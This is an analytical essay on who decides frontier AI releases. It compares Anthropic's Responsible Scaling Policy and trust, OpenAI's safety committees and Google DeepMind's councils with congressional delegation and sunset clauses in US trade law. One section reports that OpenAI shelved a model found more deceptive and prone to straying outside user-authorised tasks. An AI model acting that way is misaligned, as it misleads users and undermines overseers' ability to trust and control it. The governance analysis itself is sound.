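Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, gives the final say to chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a member of staff who runs the policy. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that assesses the catastrophic risks of its models. Staff draft the report and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the RSO then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate, and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models.

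After the two officers decide, they must send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a group of outside trustees. The board and the trust therefore ordinarily learn of a decision only after the officers have made it.

Anthropic can release new models between Risk Reports. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves the "relevant" development and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts, and uses judgement to interpret the policy. If a new public model is significantly more capable than those whose risks Anthropic has already analysed, the company must publish a separate analysis of it. The policy does not require the board or the trust to approve that analysis.

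The board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report in one situation, when what the policy calls a marginal risk analysis plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. In such an analysis, Anthropic concludes that AI systems are creating a high level of risk across the industry, but that its own models add little to the risk other developers have already caused. The extra check makes sense because every developer can make the same argument at the same time, and each can be right about its own small share while the total risk keeps growing.

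The policy does not name anyone to judge whether the comparison played a major role. Since the RSO interprets the policy, the RSO, as delegate, probably decides whether the principal gets a vote. The President has a similar advantage under Section 122, but Congress capped the size and duration of the surcharge. Anthropic's policy has no comparable limit on risk. Directors and trustees who receive the report could object that the officers misclassified the decision, but the policy does not suspend the decision while they argue.

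Version 3.2 of the policy, dated 29 April 2026, gave the trust a better way to check what management tells it. The trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic 2026, list of changes). The board is only consulted on that choice. Previously, trustees who doubted a report had no right under the policy to a second opinion. The new version also requires the company to brief the trust regularly.

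The board also gets some information from employees. Anthropic shares the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, who can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. The board receives a summary of these complaints every quarter. If a complaint concerns the RSO, at least one director must receive it.

The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, beginning with a rewrite that dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. The trust must approve certain Risk Reports, but the board could delete that requirement because it only has to consult the trustees, not get their consent. The trustees' main protection is that they can replace most of the directors.

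In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund suggested requiring board approval before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain capability level. They thought this would add little burden and make the company noticeably more accountable. The vote would also depend on the model's capabilities, whereas under the present rule it depends on the kind of argument the officers use. An officer who wanted to avoid a vote could rewrite an argument more easily than a set of test results, although Anthropic would still be interpreting the tests.

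### How the trust gets its power over the board

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The founders did not think this duty was enough. In its account of the trust, Anthropic explains that the corporate form lets directors weigh the public interest but makes them answerable only to stockholders.

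The trust was meant to supply this accountability by electing directors. Anthropic gave it this power through a special class of stock, Class T, which carries no claim on profits. Under the plan described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. They would also get advance notice of certain major actions by the board. In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that his appointment gave trust-appointed directors a majority on the seven-member board.

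Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and gave its seven co-founders Class F shares, which carry 50.1% of the vote on general matters. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), that vote elects three directors and the trust elects the other four, though one of those four seats needs an additional approval. The founders can therefore choose three of the seven directors.

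Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, and that the trust's share has no expiry date. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, their share's votes follow the split among public stockholders.

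The trustees choose their own successors. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and must notify the board's nominating committee before an appointment. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, notes that Anthropic has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on nominating committees but exempts companies controlled by a single holder. Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust's power over its board. The trust was meant to make the board more independent of management, but this power has allowed a manager onto the nominating committee.

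### Whether the trust can act

Journalists have described the trust's power differently. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important decisions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that the share-sale filing explicitly denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. Both descriptions can be right. The trust can refuse to approve a Risk Report that relies on marginal risk, but trustees who think a model is dangerous cannot otherwise cancel its release. They would have to persuade the directors they elected, or replace them with others who would overrule or dismiss the chief executive. That could easily take longer than the few weeks between a worrying test and a launch.

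The trustees also have to keep their seats on the board filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reading of the company's charter by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, found that they had left one empty. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's four directors, resigned in May 2026, a month after the trust gained its majority, and his seat was still empty on 7 October. That left the board with three directors from the trust and three from stockholders, and under the charter the chief executive breaks ties.

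If a Risk Report based on marginal risk had needed approval in those months, Dario Amodei could have approved it as chief executive and then, unless he had a conflict of interest, cast the deciding vote for it as a director. The trustees would still have had their separate vote. The President similarly gains power from a tie on the International Trade Commission, but Congress chose an even number of commissioners, while Anthropic's board had an even number of directors only because the trustees had not filled a vacancy.

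The trustees may also lack expertise in AI safety. The filing describes trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Lichtenberg names the four who were serving in October 2026: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was vacant. None of the four made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body and not an AI safety body, which seems fair. This makes the trust's right to commission outside reviews more valuable, because the trustees can hire the technical judgement they lack.

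The founders and employees may be able to overrule the trustees by acting together, which is what Mowshowitz concludes from the filing. Employees hold a separate class of stock that votes only on "certain limited matters", and this is presumably one of them. Anthropic had already said in 2023 that large enough majorities of stockholders could change the trust arrangement without the trustees' consent. There is a reasonable case for some kind of override, because trustees who choose their own successors could drift from their purpose and nobody could vote them out. But it matters who holds it, because the founders include the chief executive, whose decisions the trust is supposed to check.

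Outsiders have been unable to judge how easily any of this could happen because Anthropic kept the governing documents private. When loops wrote, the public could not see the trust agreement or a separate voting agreement, which loops thought might bind the trust in its choice of directors. Bilanz reported the same secrecy on 22 October, four days before the company filed its registration statement.

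### OpenAI's committees and its nonprofit

On 17 November 2023, the directors of the nonprofit controlling OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used their strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Employees revolted, investors pressed for a reversal, and Altman was back within four days (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

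OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not keep the company together afterwards because nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Anthropic's trust would face the same danger if its directors dismissed a popular chief executive. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees there could vote, so they would apparently not need to threaten to leave.

OpenAI's rules for approving models are in its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version set two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model at the High level needed sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needed them during development as well. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviewed the evidence for each model and recommended what to do. The chief executive or a delegate made the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk.

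The advisory group had no veto. OpenAI's leadership appointed its members and could decide without waiting for its advice, since the framework ruled out a "filibuster". The group's recommendations could still influence decisions, because leaders who ignored one would leave a record that the board could find. But the arrangement resembles Section 232, under which a member of the President's own cabinet investigates and the President decides.

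The Safety and Security Committee has much more power. It is a committee of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and is led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Its present authority comes largely from a bargain with the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based. OpenAI needed them not to object when it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, because state attorneys general supervise charities, including the foundation.

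Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published her conditions for OpenAI's restructuring in a statement of no objection, and California's, Rob Bonta, agreed to a memorandum with similar terms. The OpenAI Foundation kept the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

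These terms go further than Anthropic's in two ways. OpenAI's committee can stop a model without waiting for management to make a particular kind of argument. OpenAI's directors must also, at least on paper, leave profit out of safety decisions, while Anthropic's must balance profit against the public interest. This second condition may be hard to enforce because nobody can observe what a director is weighing in a vote.

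The conditions did less to separate the people involved. When the reorganisation took effect, Altman and every other Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the board of the company the Foundation was supposed to oversee. To reduce this overlap, the attorneys general required at least two Foundation directors to be off the company's board within a year. The committee's chair must be one of them, but may attend the company's board meetings as an observer and receives the same information as its directors.

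### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had done poorly in internal safety tests. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of the company's standards for alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what people intend. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

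No person or committee is publicly known to have made the final decision to halt. Jain explained the decision publicly, but that doesn't show that Jain had the authority to make it. Reuters attributed it to OpenAI as a company. Under the 2025 framework, the advisory group would have made a recommendation and Altman, or someone he had chosen, would have decided. The Safety and Security Committee could also have ordered the halt.

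This uncertainty limits what we can learn about delegation from the case. If the committee overruled managers who wanted to launch, it can constrain OpenAI's leadership at real commercial cost. If the managers stopped the release themselves, they and the safety staff wanted the same thing, and nobody had to use the committee's power. The second explanation is plausible because customers would not want to pay for a deceptive model that strays outside its instructions. A model that worked well for customers but was dangerous to everybody else would be a harder test of the committee's power.

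Still, the company gave up a planned release because of a test result, so its evaluations were more than a formality. The brief delay before GPT-6.2 also suggests that a developer that stops one model may lose weeks but keep its market position. This should probably reassure directors who fear that any refusal to release a model would ruin the company.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a conventional listed company whose co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of the votes. It has no equivalent of the trust or OpenAI's Foundation. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches a "critical capability level", staff must write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risks are acceptable. The company may release the model publicly only if an "appropriate corporate governance body" accepts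 the argument.

The framework gave three examples of such bodies, all internal: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. A council whose approval a safety case needs has more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group, but outsiders cannot tell from the framework which council would decide in a given case, or whether the chief executive could overrule it.

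### Outside evaluators

Several organisations outside the companies test advanced models. METR, an American nonprofit, studies how well models can carry out long tasks on their own and whether they might escape control. The UK AI Security Institute is a government research body. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. All three began testing commercial models through voluntary agreements with the developers, and none started with legal power to license a model or forbid its release.

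Evaluators can change a company's decision if they discover a danger it missed. Directors who read an alarming assessment will also find it harder to claim later that nobody warned them. But the company decides whether to act on the findings and often controls how much access the evaluators get.

The reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports are in the same position. Anthropic wants their judgements to "carry significant weight in the eyes of the public", and restricts what they publish only to protect confidential information. But it does not promise to follow their advice or wait for it. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic is also willing to host evaluators inside the company, although it wants its other proposals for pacing AI development to apply across the industry or not at all. These evaluators would learn much more than reviewers who receive a finished report, but would have no more authority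 to stop a release.

No evaluator has a veto at any of these three companies like the International Trade Commission's under Section 201. The trust at Anthropic and the Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI come closest, but both are part of their companies' own governance.

Some proposals would give outsiders real decisions to make. In 2019, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield argued for "regulatory markets", in which a government licenses private regulators and requires each AI developer to buy oversight from one of them. A developer would need its regulator's approval to operate. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have let approved private bodies certify developers, who would then have had some protection in lawsuits over harm. A developer could have refused certification and accepted the legal risk, so these bodies could not have imposed a ban.

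Anthropic favours something closer to the stronger version in principle. It concludes in its policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the whole industry is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. Until such bodies exist, Anthropic suggests, auditors and standards organisations could do some of this work voluntarily.

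Governments can also make the decision themselves. Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. Unlike an evaluator's power, this power comes from legislation, so the company cannot end it by cancelling an agreement.

### The grants compared

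The table uses the same headings as the one for the tariff statutes, with the board or other supervising body replacing Congress. The rows for OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe the 2025 documents.

| Grant | Trigger | Who makes the finding | Cap | Duration | Report to the principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive and RSO approve Risk Reports and related plans | A Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | Chief executive and RSO | No fixed limit on risk; must delay in two situations that depend on competitors | No end date | Decision, report and internal criticism, after approval |
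| Anthropic's board and LTBT approve a Risk Report | Marginal risk plays a major role in going ahead | Not specified; the RSO interprets the policy | Can only approve or refuse | No end date | The Risk Report and regular briefings |
| LTBT elects Anthropic directors | None | Trustees | Four of seven seats, one with an additional approval | No end date; trustees serve renewable one-year terms | No public filings required |
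| OpenAI's leadership decides on releases | A model that the Preparedness Framework covers | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Safeguards required at High and Critical capability | No end date | Safety and Security Committee can demand information |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee halts a release | None | The committee | None on its power to stop a model | No end date | It belongs to the Foundation's board |
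| Google DeepMind's councils accept a safety case | A model reaches a critical capability level | An internal governance body | Risks must be acceptable | No end date | Not specified |
| Outside evaluators test a model | Usually an agreement with the developer | Evaluators | Cannot stop a release | Length of the agreement | Findings to the company, sometimes published |

Section 122 and the Graham Act both have expiry dates and numerical ceilings. The company grants have neither, except that trustees serve limited terms. The companies do have triggers, but in most cases the people who want to use the power also decide whether the trigger is met, which makes the grants look more like Section 232 than Section 201.

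### Who the principal is

The comparison with Congress assumes that the body delegating power has aims of its own. Voters elect Congress separately from the President. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the president both sit on the board, and the founders' share controls the election of three of the seven directors. All the directors are responsible for a business that has to keep up with its competitors. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic told investors in a filing that it would lose to rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to build better AI. A director who blocks a powerful model on safety grounds may believe that doing so will damage the company.

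The delegation model shows why this matters. Here the policy is the amount of risk to accept, on the same scale from 0 to 1, and the delegate is an officer who always wants 0.2 more risk than is right for the public. As with tariffs, a cap of 0.8 would serve the public best, cutting its average loss from 0.040 to 0.029.

Suppose the board chooses the cap, and the directors want 0.15 more risk than the public does. For them, the right amount can be as high as 1.15 and the officer's bias is only 0.05, so their best cap is 1.15 − 0.05, or 1.1. That cap binds only when the right amount for the public is above 0.9. It lowers the public's average loss from 0.040 to about 0.038, roughly a sixth of the improvement that the public's own best cap would bring. The gain is small because the directors chose the cap that best serves their own aims.

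Anthropic's trust is meant to solve this problem by having trustees with no financial stake choose most of the board. OpenAI's Foundation was meant to do something similar, and the instruction to ignore profit in safety decisions is meant to bring the directors' aims closer to the public's. How well either arrangement works depends on whether those directors want something different from what management wants, which can't be determined from a company's formal structure.

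A more basic difference is that the public, who would bear much of the risk of a catastrophe, never delegated this power. Americans who dislike a tariff can vote against the members of Congress who authorised it, but people who would be harmed by an AI model have no vote at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google unless they own voting shares, and most of them live outside the United States. The companies developed the technology and then decided who would supervise it. Anthropic's trustees are supposed to consider everyone the company affects, but under the terms the company described in 2023, the right to enforce the trust belongs to the company itself and to large, long-standing stockholders.

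The public is represented, in a way, at OpenAI, because attorneys general can go to court to hold a charity to its purpose, and voters elect the attorneys general of Delaware and California. In 2025 the two officials used this authority to obtain conditions that the company might not have adopted by itself. But their authority depends on OpenAI having begun as a charity. A developer that started as an ordinary business, or as a public benefit corporation like Anthropic, would not have needed their consent to choose its own supervisors.

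## How expiry and renewal work in trade law

Most of the powers that AI companies give their officers and trustees have no end date. Congress has put end dates on trade powers since 1934, so that a power lapses unless legislators agree to renew it. The effect of an end date depends on how many votes are needed to cancel a power and how many are needed to renew it.

### The votes needed to cancel or renew

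Congress used to have an easier way to overrule its delegates. Many statutes contained a legislative veto, which let both houses, or sometimes only one, cancel an executive decision without sending anything to the President. The Supreme Court ended this in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and the Attorney General had suspended his deportation, but the House voted to overrule that decision. The Court held that the House's vote was "essentially legislative in purpose and effect", so it needed the Senate's agreement and had to go to the President for signature or veto.

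Since *Chadha*, a disapproval resolution has to become law to take effect, and a President will usually veto a resolution that cancels a presidential action. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each house. If all 100 senators and 435 representatives vote, either 34 senators or 146 representatives can block the override.

Renewing a grant takes an ordinary bill, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so 41 senators can let a grant lapse. A majority of the House can too, and the leaders who set the agenda can often do it by never scheduling a vote.

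Suppose the House would go along with either repeal or renewal, and every senator votes. A permanent power survives if at least 34 senators want to keep it, while an expiring power is renewed only if at least 60 do. When between 34 and 59 senators support the power, whether the President keeps it depends only on whether it has a sunset clause.

President Trump's 2019 border emergency fell within this range. He declared it to pay for a border wall after Congress refused to provide all the money. The House and Senate both voted to end the emergency, the Senate by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, short of the 286 votes needed. If Congress had needed to pass an ordinary bill to continue the emergency, the 41 senators who supported it would have been too few.

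Trump had acted under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which originally let the two houses end an emergency without the President. After *Chadha*, Congress changed the procedure to a joint resolution, which the President can veto. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) recounts that Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change, argued that if a majority of Congress and the President disagreed, they would be "at the same point of impasse" under either procedure. That seems wrong, because the majorities in both houses would have ended the emergency in 2019 if the original procedure had still been valid.

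The arithmetic has exceptions. An override needs two-thirds of the senators who vote, but ending debate takes 60 votes regardless of attendance, so an absent senator hurts a renewal more than an override. Congress can also write a fast-track procedure into a statute. For a disapproval resolution, this removes the need for 60 votes, but the President can still veto the resolution. For a renewal, it lowers the requirement to a simple majority. The sunset clause then matters only when support is between 34 and 49 senators, assuming the Vice President breaks a tie in favour of renewal. Legislators can also attach a renewal to a spending bill that few of their colleagues would be willing to block.

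Presidents also sometimes sign resolutions they oppose, as Joe Biden did in 2023 with a resolution to end the COVID-19 emergency. Of the 16 such resolutions that the Congressional Research Service had counted by February 2025, only this one became law.

An end date also constrains the President less if another law grants a similar power. When the global tariff under Section 122 expired in July 2026, the administration soon replaced it with other tariffs.

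### Who decides on renewal

The calculation so far assumes that Congress decides whether a power continues. Trade law often gives this decision to somebody else.

| Who decides | Power, action or agreement | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | 1934 Act; TPA; Section 122 tariffs after 150 days | It ends |
| President | National emergencies, every year | It ends |
| An industry that benefits | Section 301 actions, after four years | It ends |
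| The United States, Mexico and Canada together | US-Mexico-Canada Agreement | It ends in 2036 |
| Congress, by voting to leave | Membership of the World Trade Organization | It continues |
| Nobody | Section 232 tariffs | They continue |

#### The President

A national emergency ends after a year unless the President publishes a notice continuing it. Publishing the notice is very easy, and renewal has become routine. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and every President since has renewed it. The sunset clause puts no pressure on the President, because the President decides whether to renew the emergency.

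Congress was supposed to provide a second check. Under the 1976 Act, each house must meet every six months to "consider a vote" on ending an emergency. Representative Romano Mazzoli told the House in 1975 that "we are consciously and deliberately forcing ourselves to come to grips" with the problem. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee did review the Iran emergency twice in 1980, under Frank Church, who had helped lead the work that produced the Act. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of Congress or its committees discussing whether to end an emergency again until 2005 or later.

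Legislators could skip these reviews because the emergency continued whether or not they met. If it had ended without a vote, its supporters would at least have had a reason to hold one. Even a compulsory review is therefore much weaker than an expiry date if skipping it has no consequence.

When an emergency ends, the Act also stops the use of emergency powers but protects much of what the President has already done. It preserves unfinished proceedings and penalties that people have already incurred, according to the text printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*. If a tariff was lawful, importers would probably stop paying it but get no refund.

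#### The industry that benefits

A Section 301 action ends after four years unless the original petitioner, or a domestic industry that benefits from the action, requests continuation in the last 60 days. One request is enough to prevent expiry, and the USTR must then review how well the action has worked. Importers who pay the tariff have no matching right to end it.

Trump's 2018 tariffs on Chinese goods came up for expiry in 2022. Domestic producers asked to keep them, so the tariffs stayed in force during the review, which ended in 2024 with higher rates on several products, including electric cars. An expiry date of this kind mostly tests whether anyone still wants the protection, which is an easy test to pass because a tariff nearly always helps some producer.

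Section 232 tariffs aren't subject to even this test. Trump's 2018 steel tariffs outlasted his first term, and Biden replaced some with quotas but kept the rest.

#### The treaty partners

The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which took effect in July 2020, is the first American free trade agreement with a sunset clause. The Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026) traces the clause to the first Trump administration, which wanted the agreement to end after five years unless the President chose to continue it. An American trade official argued that agreements otherwise go out of date, and that governments need political pressure to revise them. Canada and Mexico objected that companies would hesitate to invest under an agreement that might soon end.

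The United States, Mexico and Canada set a 16-year term for their trade agreement, the USMCA, with a joint review after six years. If all three heads of government confirm in writing at the review that they want to continue, a new 16-year term begins. If any of them does not, the governments must hold a review every year until all three confirm or the agreement ends in 2036. Any country can also withdraw with six months' notice.

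At the first joint review of the USMCA, on 1 July 2026, Canada and Mexico supported renewal, but the United States did not agree to renew the agreement "in its current form". USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026), which reports this decision, mentions the agreement's shortcomings and American trade deficits. Renewal would have extended the agreement to 2042, according to CBS News' *U.S. says it won't extend key trade deal with Canada and Mexico*.

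By late September, the United States was negotiating with Mexico but had announced no formal talks with Canada. In August it had imposed 50% tariffs on certain Canadian products under Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930, which covers discrimination against American commerce. The USMCA had still not been renewed by 18 November, when the Canadian Prime Minister, Mark Carney, met Trump in China. Carney described the negotiations as "two steps forward, one step back" (Percival, 2026, *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact*).

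Refusing to renew did the United States little harm at first, because the agreement has ten years left to run. The United States can refuse again every year and ask for something in return for renewing, while companies in all three countries have to decide where to build factories without knowing whether the agreement will last. The refusal created the political pressure the official wanted, but those who warned about uncertainty also had a point. Under the original five-year proposal, though, the agreement could already have ended.

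Robert Lighthizer, who negotiated the clause as U.S. Trade Representative, told Congress that it would give legislators more oversight than an "eternal" agreement. So far the clause has mainly strengthened the President. Congress approved the agreement by 385 votes to 41 in the House and 89 to 10 in the Senate, but the implementing law only requires the administration to consult Congress before a review and does not expressly require Congress to approve the decision on renewal. In its report on that law, the Senate Finance Committee maintained that the country cannot withdraw from such an agreement without Congress's consent. But a President who declines to renew the agreement isn't withdrawing from it, even though it will eventually end.

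A sunset clause can work against Congress, even though Congress delegated the power. If Congress wants an arrangement to continue but the President controls the renewal, the President can end it by doing nothing. Congress could require its own approval for a decision not to renew, but only by statute, probably over a veto.

The USMCA expires unless all three governments agree to extend it. Congress chose the opposite rule when it approved membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1994. Its approval continues unless it enacts a resolution to withdraw, which it can vote on every five years. The House rejected withdrawal by 363 votes to 56 in 2000 and by 338 to 86 in 2005. Members introduced two more resolutions in the 2019–2020 Congress, but neither got a vote.

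### The record of Trade Promotion Authority

Congress itself has to renew Trade Promotion Authority, and it has twice let the authority lapse for about eight years before renewing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Votes on Free Trade Agreements and Trade Promotion Authority* (2024) counts seven measures that granted or extended the authority after 1974.

| Law | What it did | When the authority ended |
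|---|---|---|
| Trade Act of 1974 | Created fast track | January 1980, but Congress extended it first |
| Trade Agreements Act of 1979 | Extended it for eight years | January 1988 |
| Trade and Tariff Act of 1984 | Opened it to two-country free trade agreements | Same date |
| Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988 | Renewed it after a gap of some months | June 1991, extended to June 1993 |
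| 1993 extension | Allowed time to finish the talks that created the WTO | April 1994 |
| Trade Act of 2002 | Renewed it after eight years | June 2005, extended to July 2007 |
| TPA-2015 | Renewed it after eight years | July 2018, extended to 1 July 2021 |

The first long lapse began under Bill Clinton. The House defeated a renewal in 1998 by 243 votes to 180, and passed one for George W. Bush in 2002 by three votes. The authority lapsed again in 2007, after Democrats won control of Congress. Congress has not renewed it since it expired in 2021. Biden did not ask for a renewal. Congress can act without a request, but it has usually waited for the President to make one.

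#### The option to disapprove an extension

Three of these laws divided the authority into two periods. TPA-2015 ran until 1 July 2018, with a three-year extension if the President requested it and Congress did not object. Trump requested the extension on 20 March 2018, and neither house objected. Under this design, the authority still expires at the end of the second period, but the sunset is weaker at the end of the first, when opponents have to win a vote to stop the extension.

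They do not have to overcome a veto, however. Under the 2015 law, either house could block the extension by itself with an "extension disapproval resolution". This is compatible with *Chadha* because a house can change how it conducts its own votes without making law. The trade committees could prevent a vote, since neither house could consider a resolution that they had not reported. Both houses did vote in 1991, when George H. W. Bush wanted to negotiate with Mexico. The House rejected a disapproval resolution by 231 votes to 192, and the Senate rejected another by 59 to 36.

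#### What the deadlines did

The expiry dates seem to have hurried negotiators. The United States signed its agreement with Canada on 2 January 1988, the agreements that created the WTO on 15 April 1994, and its agreement with South Korea on 30 June 2007, in each case on the last day that fast track would cover the agreement. A foreign government that wants a deal has good reason to settle before fast track expires, but it may also hold out for a better offer because the American negotiator is running out of time.

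Under the lapse rule, an agreement signed before the authority expires can still get a fast-track vote afterward. Congress approved the agreements with South Korea, Colombia and Panama in October 2011, more than four years after the 2002 authority ended. George W. Bush had submitted the Colombia agreement in April 2008, but the House voted 224 to 195 to suspend its fast-track timetable, changing its own rules to avoid a vote that the statute required.

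Presidents kept making trade deals after TPA expired in 2021. The Congressional Research Service describes a series of narrower agreements that they did not submit to Congress, including one with Japan on critical minerals in 2023 and others with the United Kingdom and the European Union in 2025. The lapse took away the promise of a vote in Congress, but it also freed Presidents from the obligations that came with TPA, which benefited any President who wanted only small agreements.

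After the Biden administration signed a trade agreement with Taiwan in June 2023 without asking Congress for approval, Congress passed a law that approved the agreement and required its approval for any further agreement under the same initiative. That was a fairly strong response, but it covered only one trading partner, and Congress had to pass a new statute to make it.

### What Congress gained from renewals

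Renewals gave Congress regular chances to change the terms. In 1948 a Republican Congress renewed the 1934 Act for a single year and required the Tariff Commission to estimate "peril points", or how far the duty on each product could fall before domestic producers suffered serious harm. A President who cut a duty further had to explain why. Democrats regained Congress and removed the peril points in 1949, but another Democratic Congress restored them in 1951. The 1951 renewal also put into law an escape clause for injured industries, a predecessor of Section 201.

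The 1955 renewal of the President's temporary power to cut tariffs probably had a larger effect than its supporters expected. In return for the extension, protectionist legislators obtained a provision letting the President restrict imports that threatened national security, including by raising tariffs. Congress later rewrote this provision as Section 232. It had no end date, so later Congresses never had a renewal at which to bargain over its terms.

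The 2015 renewal gave Congress more control over negotiations. For the first time, the objectives covered currency manipulation, the practice of holding down a currency's value to make exports cheaper. The administration also had to publish the text of an agreement 60 days before signing it, and one house could withdraw fast track if the administration had failed to consult it properly.

Democrats used the same renewal to bargain over aid for workers who lose their jobs to imports. On 12 June 2015 the House voted on the trade authority and the aid separately, and the bill needed both to pass. The trade authority passed by 219 to 211, but the aid failed by 302 to 126, partly because many Democrats who favoured it voted no to block the whole bill. The House passed the trade authority alone six days later. Supporters in the Senate then got exactly the 60 votes they needed to end debate, and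 with one fewer the authority would have stayed lapsed, at least for the moment. Congress passed the aid in a separate bill, and President Obama signed both bills on the same day.

Scholars disagree about how much review an expiry date produces. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), Jacob Gersen argued that an expiry date lets legislators decide a second time, with better information about how a law has worked. Gersen thought this especially useful for newly recognised risks, because the first decision about them is likely to be poorly informed. Rebecca Kysar was more sceptical. *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), Kysar's study of expiring tax provisions, argued that each renewal gives legislators another chance to extract support from the interest groups that depend on the provision.

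The trade record partly fits both the learning and the bargaining accounts. Peril points and the escape clause responded to complaints about earlier tariff cuts, which looks like learning from experience. But Congress added, removed and restored peril points within three years, too short a time to have learned enough about tariffs to explain the reversals. Changes in party control and the need for votes explain them better. The yearly renewals of emergencies look like neither learning nor bargaining, since nobody with the power to refuse takes part. Expiry seems to produce a serious review when the people deciding on renewal might refuse it, though even then the review may be about what they can get in exchange for agreeing.

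### The House rules of 2025

Congress can also disable a check it has written into law. The National Emergencies Act lets opponents of an emergency force a vote on ending it. A committee has 15 calendar days to report a resolution to end the emergency, and the full chamber must then vote within three more days. In early 2025, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted to use this procedure against the emergencies behind Trump's tariffs on Canada and Mexico.

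On 11 March the House adopted a rule that no remaining day of that year's session would count as a calendar day for these resolutions, so the fifteenth day would never arrive. Roll Call's *House majority rules* (2025) reports that Republican leaders put the provision into a rule for debating a bill to keep the government open. In April the House also stopped the count until 30 September for the emergency behind the global tariffs, Lawfare noted. In September it extended that block to the end of March 2026, by 213 votes to 211, according to Reason's *House Republicans Just Voted To Give Even More Tariff Power Away*.

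The National Taxpayers Union's *The House of Representatives Should Not Change Its Rules* objected that leaders had placed these provisions in rules for other, must-pass bills, so members never voted on them separately. This helped members avoid blame, because a vote on the tariffs would have forced Republicans to oppose either the President or constituents paying higher prices, while a procedural vote attracted much less attention.

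Both parties have waived this procedure. House Democrats did so twice in 2021 to block votes on ending the COVID-19 emergency. Jim McGovern, who chaired the Rules Committee in 2021, led the objections when Republicans did it in 2025. Nobody outside the House could make it follow the statute's timetable.

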